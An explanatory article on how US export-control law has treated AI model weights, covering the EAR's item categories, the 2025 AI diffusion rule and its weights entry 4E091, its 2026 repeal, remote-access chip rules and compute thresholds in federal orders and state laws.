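# Model weights as controlled items in export control and national security rules

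## What model weights are and how export controls work

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Export controls are laws that require an exporter to get permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. They have only recently been applied to model weights. In January 2025 the United States government issued a rule requiring licences for the weights of the most advanced models, but it never enforced the rule and later removed it. In June 2026 it put two named models from the company Anthropic under a licence requirement for 18 days. Both measures used the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover United States exports of goods, software and technology with civil and military uses and are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). To apply such rules to weights,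 officials and companies have to know what counts as one model and when two things are the same model. This is often unclear, whereas for a physical product such as a machine tool it is usually obvious.

### The parts of a model

The preamble to BIS's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes an AI model as a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input and returns a result, such as text or an image. The design and arrangement of those operations is the model's architecture. Many of the operations use adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which make some intermediate results count for more than others. In symbols, a model computes y = f(x, w), where x is the input, y the output, f the architecture and w the full list of weights.

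Engineers write f, but training sets the values of w. Before training, the weights hold more or less arbitrary values and the output is close to meaningless. During training, the developer feeds large amounts of data through the model while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve them. When training stops, the values of w stay fixed. Running the model means computing f with those values, and answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.

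Anyone who wants to control a model will look at the weights first. BIS explains that developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, or competitors can reverse engineer them, and that either route may be much easier than training new weights. Weights are also easy to carry. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone with the weights, the matching architecture and enough computing power can run a private copy.

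Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone may then download, run and change this open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and typically sells hosted access, in which users send requests to the provider's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. Hosted users never see the weights, architecture or source code, a point that matters a good deal in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order. Developers can also make a new model from an old one by fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, so the new model gains abilities from the other even though its developer never had the other model's weights.

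### Items, codes and licences

The glossary of the EAR, BIS's *Part 772*, divides every "item" the regulations can cover into software, technology and commodities. Software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Technology is information necessary for the development, production or use of an item (the full definition adds repair, installation and a few other activities). It can take any form, including a blueprint, a table, a design file or a conversation. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology.

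Weights are hard to classify under this scheme. A weights file contains numbers and no instructions, so "program" describes it poorly, even though BIS described an AI model as a whole as a software program. Rozenshtein treats weights as technology, as did the January 2025 rule. The classification matters because the EAR apply some rules to technology that they do not apply to all software.

BIS's *Part 734* applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to nearly every item in the United States and to every US-origin item anywhere in the world. The EAR also cover some foreign-made items, for instance those in which controlled US content exceeds 10 or 25 per cent of the value, depending on the destination. They generally don't cover published information and software. An item subject to the EAR may still not need a licence, because BIS's *Part 736* lets exporters proceed without one unless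 the regulations expressly require it.

Most such requirements start from the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read one. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the product group: A for equipment and components, B for production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. The remaining digits indicate why the government controls the item and distinguish one entry from another. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99.

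Once the exporter knows the item's ECCN, they check a chart of countries against reasons for control. If the destination has an X under any reason that applies to the item, the export needs a licence. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad under a fictional entry, 2A000, which is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X under national security but not anti-terrorism, so the export needs a licence. The exporter must then either apply for a licence, which is BIS's authorisation for the export, or find a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations for anyone who meets its conditions. One exception in the example only covers shipments up to $5,000, so it doesn't apply, though another might.

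BIS can also bypass the list by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specific exports now need a licence. The requirement binds that company without a public rulemaking. According to BIS guidance (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy BIS will use to judge applications and how to apply. A recipient who ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for breaking any other licence requirement.

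### A chip and a drawing

Consider a processor for training AI models, fast enough to fall under ECCN 3A090, and an engineering drawing of its circuits.

The chip is a commodity, and its path is easy to follow because it is in only one place at a time and the seller no longer has it after a sale. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to several groups of countries, including those under a United States arms embargo, such as China, and also to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the list and its exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. If a Malaysian company with no American parent buys the chip, shipping it to Malaysia is an export and needs a licence. Reselling it to Thailand is a reexport, a shipment from one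 foreign country to another, and the EAR still apply because the chip is of American origin. Selling it to another firm in Malaysia is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

The drawing is technology, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists technology associated with these chips under 3E001. BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so emailing the drawing to Malaysia is an export, just as shipping the chip is. Unlike the chip, the drawing stays with the sender, and the recipient gets a copy.

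The company can even export the drawing without sending it anywhere. Suppose a Malaysian engineer on a temporary work visa reads it on a screen in California. The engineer is a "foreign person", meaning someone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident and has no protected status such as asylum. Letting a foreign person inspect controlled technology, or explaining it aloud to them, "releases" it. A release inside the United States counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and is called a deemed export. Like any other export, it needs a licence only if the controls on that item and country require one. Selling the engineer the chip in California would not be a deemed export.

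The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form that a machine executes. Weights are hard to classify under this rule, and their classification matters to every AI company with foreign staff. If weights are technology, it may be a deemed export when a foreign employee opens the file in San Francisco, but not if weights are more like object code. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

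Where an entry covers technology "required" for a product, it covers only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance, so not every drawing of a controlled chip is covered. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled at 400 megahertz and above. If production methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 or more, only D and E are required technology. In this case, export law controls information based on what it enables someone to make, regardless of the file or paper it is on.

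### What counts as one model

The example of the drawing shows that export law can in principle control information. The harder problem with weights is deciding what counts as one model and when two sets of weights are the same model.

It can be unclear how many models a developer has. For example, a developer might sell hosted access to a model named Heron, which it trained once, over three months. It keeps one copy of the weights in Virginia and another in Oregon. In June it fine-tunes the weights so that Heron refuses more requests for malicious code. It then loads the new weights onto its servers, keeps the old files as backups and doesn't change the name.

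Customers would count one model, because the price list has one name on it. An engineer counting files would find four, two old and two new, but only two distinct sets of weights. If a model is whatever a training run produces, the count depends on whether June's fine-tuning was a second run or the last part of the first. If a model is a level of ability, the count depends on the test. The old and new versions may be equal at mathematics but differ widely in their ability to write malicious code, and a rival's unrelated model with the same scores would arguably be the same model too. If "the model" means the running service, there is one. It continued when all the weights changed, and it would end if the developer switched off the servers, even though all four files would survive.

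Rozenshtein asks whether a control on a model might extend to the weights alone, to dangerous content that the model produces, or to any access to the running model. A control on the weights alone would not affect an ordinary customer of a hosted model, who uses the model without receiving its weights, but a control on access could.

Philosophy's distinction between types and tokens clears up part of the confusion. The word "banana" contains three letters if one counts types (b, a, n) and six if one counts tokens (the individual marks on the page). Heron's original weights are a type, a pattern of numbers, and the files in Virginia and Oregon are two tokens of it. Each token has a location, can cross a border and is gone when someone wipes the disk, but the type has no location and is unaffected by wiping one disk while another copy exists. A chip design is also a type, and the chips made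 to it are tokens, but making another chip takes a factory, while making another token of the weights takes only a copy command. Export law uses both concepts implicitly, since an ECCN describes a type of item and exporters ship tokens of it.

Deciding when two tokens belong to the same type requires a criterion of identity, which is a statement of the form "x and y are the same K exactly when they stand in relation R". In the logician Gottlob Frege's example, two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel. The strictest criterion for models would be that two files hold the same model exactly when they have the same architecture and the same number in every position. A copy with one altered digit would then count as a different model, which seems too strict for a rule meant to stop people from carrying a dangerous model abroad.

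A tolerance cannot consistently define when two versions are the same model. Suppose a rule treats versions as the same if they differ by no more than, say, 1 per cent on some measure. A and B may differ by 0.9 per cent, B and C by 0.9 per cent, and A and C by 1.8 per cent. Under the rule, A would be the same model as B, and B the same as C, but A would not be the same as C, which is a contradiction. A rule could avoid this by measuring every version against one fixed reference version, but someone would have to choose the reference, and the rule would define only what a licence or prohibition covers, not sameness in general.

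BIS has already had to draw lines like this for hardware. Its glossary defines a supercomputer as a computing system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), or 200 of single-precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. Without the volume limit, an exporter could describe one large machine as several small ones, or an official could count all the computers on a campus as one supercomputer. Weights have no volume, so a rule for weights can't use this kind of limit.

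The glossary treats altered designs inconsistently. A note to the definition of "technology" says that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. The definition of "specially designed", which helps determine whether certain parts and software are controlled, is less strict. One of its exclusions covers an item with the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an uncontrolled product already in production. For software, "form" means design, logic flow and algorithms. Two models with the same architecture but entirely different weights arguably share all of these, even if one is highly capable and the other has never been trained. Only function and performance would then distinguish them.

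A licensing rule has to be applied to a specific item, even if the rule describes items without naming them. ECCN 3A090, for example, names no particular chip and covers whatever passes its thresholds. If a rule covers models above some level of ability, an exporter must know whether to test Heron as trained or as fine-tuned, and whether a test result from May still holds after an update in June. An exporter who asks for an official classification also has to define the item, because BIS issues its determinations for each item identified in the request. Even an is-informed letter, which can arrive overnight, has to specify the items it covers, and whoever gets the boundary wrong faces penalties. If the drafters don't say when a changed model counts as a new item, the exporter decides first, when choosing whether the new file needs a new licence, and BIS decides again later, when choosing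 whether to bring a case.

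## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and the control of weights

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of it was about chips. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and most countries would face a cap on how many they could receive. A shorter, more novel part added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. BIS meant the chip controls to stop adversaries from training such a model, and 4E091 to stop them from getting a copy of someone else's.

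### What 4E091 covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10^26 or more "operations". BIS defined a parameter as any value that a model learns during training, including weights (numbers the model multiplies by) and biases (numbers it adds). The definition excluded the code and any settings that engineers choose, such as the number of layers. Operations were the calculations done in training, including later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the data.

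Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, took 0.98 × 10^26 operations to train over three months and another 0.03 × 10^26 to fine-tune in June. Under the definition, fine-tuning adds to a model's total rather than restarting it, so the June weights have a total of 1.01 × 10^26 operations and fall under 4E091. The older weights, kept on the same company's backup disks under the same name, do not. The definition can therefore cover one version of a product and not another.

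Whether 4E091 covers a file of weights depends on how the weights were produced, including the number of training operations. Inspectors can't simply read that number from the file the way they can measure a chip's speed, so BIS would have had to rely largely on developers' records.

BIS excluded open-weight models from the entry, along with models made by giving open-weight models a limited amount of further training. It also excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. A developer could make that comparison itself, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a classification. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would drop out of the entry without BIS having to amend it.

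### Who could receive the weights

Sending 4E091 weights to any country required a licence or a licence exception. The outcome of an application depended mostly on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS listed 18 foreign destinations that it considered low risk: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Applications for these destinations had a presumption of approval. Recipients headquartered anywhere else outside the United States faced a presumption of denial, including those in Poland, Israel and India as well as China and Russia.

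The preamble bases the presumption of denial on the destination, while the regulation bases it on where the end user or its ultimate parent is headquartered. An American company's office in an unlisted country would therefore be subject to the presumption under one text but not the other.

Most transfers to the favoured group would not have needed an application, because BIS created a licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). An exporter could use it for weights only if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a listed country (the list included the United States), the recipient was not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and the facility storing the weights met certain security conditions. A French company could receive weights under AIA at a data centre in Paris or India, and Heron's developer could send a copy to its own data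 centre in Brazil. An Indian company's subsidiary in Paris could not receive weights under AIA, and a licence application to send them there would face a presumption of denial.

The security conditions required the data centre to meet a federal standard for highly sensitive government systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting meant to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. The weights had to be kept on devices that held no other organisation's data.

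BIS also required operators to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and to cap its output rate. If someone could still extract all the weights within six months under that cap, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as an application programming interface (API) that only runs or fine-tunes the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, extraction in six months requires about 9 kilobytes per second, roughly the rate at which a chatbot produces text for a few dozen simultaneous users. Practically every commercial service running a model of this size would therefore have needed a narrow interface.

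Letting foreign employees open a file of model weights could also count as a deemed export. BIS exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed country. A Malaysian engineer on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could therefore open the file without a licence, but would have needed one at the American branch of an Israeli company. It was not clear that the exemption covered a visiting researcher who was on neither company's staff.

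### Weights trained abroad

Foreign direct product rules have long made some items produced abroad subject to the EAR because they were made with American technology or with equipment derived from it. The diffusion rule added such a rule for model weights. BIS treated a data centre as a factory, with the chips and servers as its "major components" and the weights as its product. If the weights met the definition in 4E091 and the chips were subject to the EAR and on the control list, the weights were subject to the EAR wherever they were sent next.

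Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip using American software. An older foreign direct product rule already puts that chip under the EAR. A data centre in Norway buys the chip, and a French company uses it and thousands of others to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Even if the French company had no American staff, investors or customers, it would have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a company in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The weights would still have been controlled if they were later fine-tuned on chips outside American control.

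BIS applied the rule to weights made abroad with American technology because it considered them as dangerous as weights made at home. It also said that nobody could train a model above 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. If so, the rule would have covered most models of this size anywhere. It would also have given foreign developers a reason to look for chips made without American technology.

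BIS was also worried about the opposite case, in which a foreign company trains a model inside the United States. For example, a Singaporean firm's California subsidiary might rent chips in the United States from an American cloud provider. The provider could hand the trained weights to the subsidiary without their leaving the country, but the parent company would probably want them too. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a red flag and to ask whether it planned to export the model. A provider that ignored the risk might have aided and abetted a violation.

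### BIS's argument, premise by premise

BIS rested the control on four premises:

- The weights are the part of an advanced model that an adversary lacks.
- An adversary can't make its own without thousands of advanced chips.
- Training compute is a reasonable proxy for what a model can do.
- A single diversion may be impossible to reverse.

Weights are what adversaries lack for any particular closed model, since competitors can often find or reconstruct the other parts. BIS added that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping with biological weapons. But a government that cannot get an American model can still get others. BIS acknowledged that weights trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already on servers across the globe, and it expected increasingly powerful models from foreign sources. Since then, open-weight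 models have been surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere, as Vagle (2026) reports in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

An adversary therefore lacks only the difference between the best closed weights and the best it can train or download. BIS built the entry around that difference and let closed models drop out once a published model overtook them. That is a fair answer, but it means 4E091 protected a temporary lead rather than a lasting secret. BIS sized one of its chip allowances to keep foreign data centres about 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier, which suggests how large a lead it had in mind.

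A rough calculation supports BIS on the chips. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, too many to smuggle in suitcases.

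Whether adversaries can get that many chips by other means depends partly on policy, however, and policy has changed. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Companies could also rent computing power, because BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying it over the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

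The 2025 rule included some protection against renting. Buyers who received chips under AIA had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the listed countries enough computing to train a 4E091 model. But the rule's national caps were loose enough that a country BIS did not trust with 4E091 weights could in principle have produced some. Most countries could each receive chips with a total processing performance (TPP, BIS's measure of computing power) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them. By the calculation above, 50,000 chips running together would reach 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS expected the cap to allow any model "short of the frontier", and it may have assumed that the frontier would be far beyond 10^26 by 2027.

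The link between compute and ability is looser than the other premises assume. According to BIS, researchers generally agree that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". But architectures and training methods change, and BIS itself noted that developers of closed models had used proprietary algorithmic advances to get more ability out of the same computing resources. Two models just above the threshold may therefore differ a good deal in ability, and an efficient model just below it may be more dangerous than either. BIS claimed only that compute was a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures. Compute is also a practical measure because developers set a compute budget before training starts and so know in advance whether the control will apply.

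BIS already used a different measure, benchmark scores, when it compared closed models with the best published one. If those scores can justify releasing a model from control, they can arguably justify controlling one too. But benchmark results are available only after training, and a developer who wants a low score can probably get one.

BIS gave the permanence of a leak as its reason for presuming denial. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities for good, and it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading. That is hard to dispute, but it's less clear that a licence requirement prevents leaks, since someone who steals the weights bypasses the licensing process. The storage conditions would have made theft harder, but only for copies held abroad. Heron's developer would have had to guard a copy in Paris to a federal standard, but the export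 licence rule didn't govern how it guarded the originals in Virginia and Oregon. In BIS's defence, its power here is over exports, and each additional copy abroad creates another opportunity for theft.

A thief can keep stolen weights forever, but they become outdated as better models appear. How much this reduces the danger depends on the threat. Stolen weights would do little to help China catch up with the United States once better ones are common, but they would be about as useful to a terrorist trying to make a pathogen five years after the theft as on the day it happened. BIS cited both threats, yet it was willing to stop controlling a closed model once a more powerful one had been published, reasoning that nobody would then have an incentive to divert it. In the pathogen case, controlling the model may be futile by then, but the model could still be dangerous.

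The four premises do not by themselves explain why Spain got a presumption of approval and Poland a presumption of denial. BIS said it had chosen countries whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI for purposes that the United States shared, but it did not explain its decision for each country. Foreign governments objected in large part to the country tiers, and the rule's critics mostly did not dispute its reasoning about weights.

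### Weights as technology

BIS classified model weights as technology (E), which made them subject to the deemed-export rule. BIS therefore had to write an exemption so that American laboratories could keep their foreign staff at work. Foreign employees would have been much less of a problem if BIS had classified weights as software (D), because the rule excludes object code, and a weights file is more like object code than source code.

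The idea of "releasing" technology doesn't fit weights well. An engineer can learn how to make a circuit by looking at a drawing of it, but learns nothing by opening a file of 70 billion weights. The risk is that the engineer will copy the file. The exemption shows that BIS still thought access by foreign staff was, or at least could be, a release.

Entry 4E091 avoided another difficulty with controlling technology. Many technology entries cover only the portion "required" for a controlled product's performance, which an expert can often pick out in a drawing. Probably nobody could say which numbers in a 70-billion-parameter model are responsible for its ability to write malicious code. Exporters didn't have to identify them because 4E091 named the parameters themselves as the controlled item.

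The EAR defines technology as information, so requiring a license to share it may conflict with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections either way. Classifying weights as software instead of technology would not have removed the question, since American courts have also treated source code as speech.

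### From non-enforcement to repeal

The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions for storing weights. They never had to meet either deadline, because BIS announced in May 2025, just before the first one, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it.

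An agency amends its regulations by publishing the amendment in the Federal Register, which BIS did on 19 November 2026. Many commentators wrongly treat this announcement, made a year and a half earlier, as the repeal. Between the two dates, 4E091 remained in the regulations, including in June 2026, when the government put two Anthropic models under a licence requirement. A company that exported covered weights during that period without a licence or an exception would have broken the rule, although BIS had promised not to enforce it.

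The difference had practical effects. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear throughout this period which parts of the rule still applied, because some of them had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. For example, since 2023, sales of chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was. The diffusion rule rewrote the paragraph containing that requirement, presumably because a worldwide licence made part of it redundant. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, exporters could wonder whether these sales still needed one. BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 to confirm that the 2023 requirement remained in force, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a trade lawyers' alert.

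BIS repealed the diffusion rule as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. The title of Gayed's (2026) investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, includes the interim final rule's citation. The amendment removed 4E091 and several licence exceptions. It kept both an exception for companies that make or store chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

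In its summary of the 2026 rule, BIS gives no separate reason for dropping 4E091. It says only that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and that the amendment formalises the decision of May 2025. When it announced that decision, BIS argued that the diffusion rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster recall that the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. These objections concern the rule as a whole, mainly its treatment of chips and countries, and don't address the argument that weights are easy to copy and hard to recover. BIS could, without contradiction, have repealed the rule and still believed all four of its 2025 premises.

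### The control that replaced it

The new rule deals with rented computing. Following an executive order on terminology, BIS uses "super intelligence" in the rule where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is therefore about ordinary AI chips and servers. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

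A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips with the knowledge that they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or the power of about 760 H100s. BIS will review applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence, and data centres that already served them had 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

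An operator could stay under a threshold for "a data centre" by splitting a large customer's work between several buildings, a counting problem much like the one for models. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS addresses this by adding up "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 20,000 advanced chips in Malaysia and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the 2025 rule, the weights would have been a controlled item because of the chips used to train them. Sending them to China would have required an American licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Under the 2026 rule, BIS can stop the data centre from getting the chips or using them for this customer, but the control list no longer has an entry for the resulting weights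 if the training goes ahead anyway.

### What still applies to unpublished weights

Closed weights are still subject to the EAR after the removal of 4E091 if they are unpublished and are either in the United States or of US origin. 4E091 was the only entry written for them, so most will now be EAR99. Specialised models may be exceptions. If a company trained a model only to design a controlled chip, for example, BIS might regard its weights as technology required for that chip, and the question of which weights are "required" would arise again.

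Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence. They still need one for embargoed destinations, for many of the companies and people on BIS's restricted-party lists, and for prohibited uses such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Heron's developer could today send its weights without a licence to a commercial data centre in India, or even to an ordinary company in China, as long as it had no reason to suspect a prohibited user or use. The 2025 storage conditions would not apply to the copy, and the developer's foreign employees would not normally need a licence to open the file.

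The EAR mostly has even less reach over weights that a foreign company trains abroad. The foreign direct product rule for weights depended on entry 4E091, so with that entry gone the rule covers nothing, even if every chip in the data centre is subject to the EAR. The 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access. BIS had long held in advisory opinions that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology, as Wiley Rein note.

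BIS can still require a licence for particular weights by sending the developer an is-informed letter. But the EAR has no standing definition of "model weights" now that 4E091 is gone, because the glossary entry for the term only referred to 4E091. BIS therefore has to specify in any letter about weights which files it covers.

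## Training compute as the test of which models are covered

The figure of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By the time BIS removed the figure from export law along with 4E091, three American states had written it into their own laws.

### From a description to a number

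The order identified the models it covered in two ways. One was a written definition of a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A chatbot could meet the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request.

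A developer can't apply that description before training a model, and may disagree with the government about it afterwards. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and set interim ones itself. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The lower threshold covered biological models trained with far less compute than the general threshold required. For example, the protein model ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is a hundredth of the general threshold but ten times the biological one.

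The reports had to cover training plans, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

The wording differs slightly in another provision of the order, under which Commerce was to propose rules making American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. That provision covered a model if it "requires" more than 10^26 operations. The drafters probably meant the same thing in both places, but the amount of computing a model requires depends on the best known training method and falls as methods improve, while the amount used to train it stays fixed.

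In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), to make the reporting permanent. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

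The proposal did not say when one training run ends and the next begins. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. A developer who used 9 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning six months later would have exceeded the threshold only if the two counted as one run. BIS never had to settle the question, because President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and BIS did not finalise the proposal.

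### The definitions that followed

A Treasury Department rule from the same period remained in force after the change of president. It has restricted American investment in certain Chinese technology companies since 2 January 2025, and its compute thresholds are lower. Americans may not invest in the development of an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the data is mainly biological, and they must notify the Treasury of investments involving systems above 10^23. An American therefore may not fund the development of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in Shanghai, although the same model developed in San Francisco would fall under none of the state laws. In December 2025 Congress directed the Treasury to write new investment regulations.

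California followed with SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. It calls a general-purpose model a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding model. (Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.) Unlike the definition in the 2023 order, this one does not mention dangerous abilities, which come up only in the duties it triggers.

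A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

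New York's RAISE Act originally covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The two tests roughly coincided. By the calculation in the previous section, 10^26 operations take an H100 chip about 2.9 million days, or 70 million hours, which costs $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1.40 an hour, the total would be just under $100 million, and a model slightly over the compute threshold would not have been covered.

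New York's legislature dropped the cost test when it amended the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with California's revenue test. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) follows California's wording on which computing operations count almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

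Illinois used the same formula in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Latham & Watkins confirm that the enacted version contains the 10^26 threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026. The act also requires yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" by its ability in cyber operations and contains no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold using a classified benchmarking process. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, may give the government access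 for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under its terms the order cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence.

A model's ability is closer to what worries the government than its training compute is. The NSA could also, in principle, measure ability from the weights alone, which isn't possible for training compute. But developers can't tell in advance whether a planned model will be covered, and outsiders can't tell at all. In August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Next Web reported that the model thresholds were also classified. Which models the framework covers was still an open question in mid-October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions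 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

| Measure | Threshold | Which operations count | Who must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Those used to train the model; no list of stages | Companies developing, or intending to develop, such models | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
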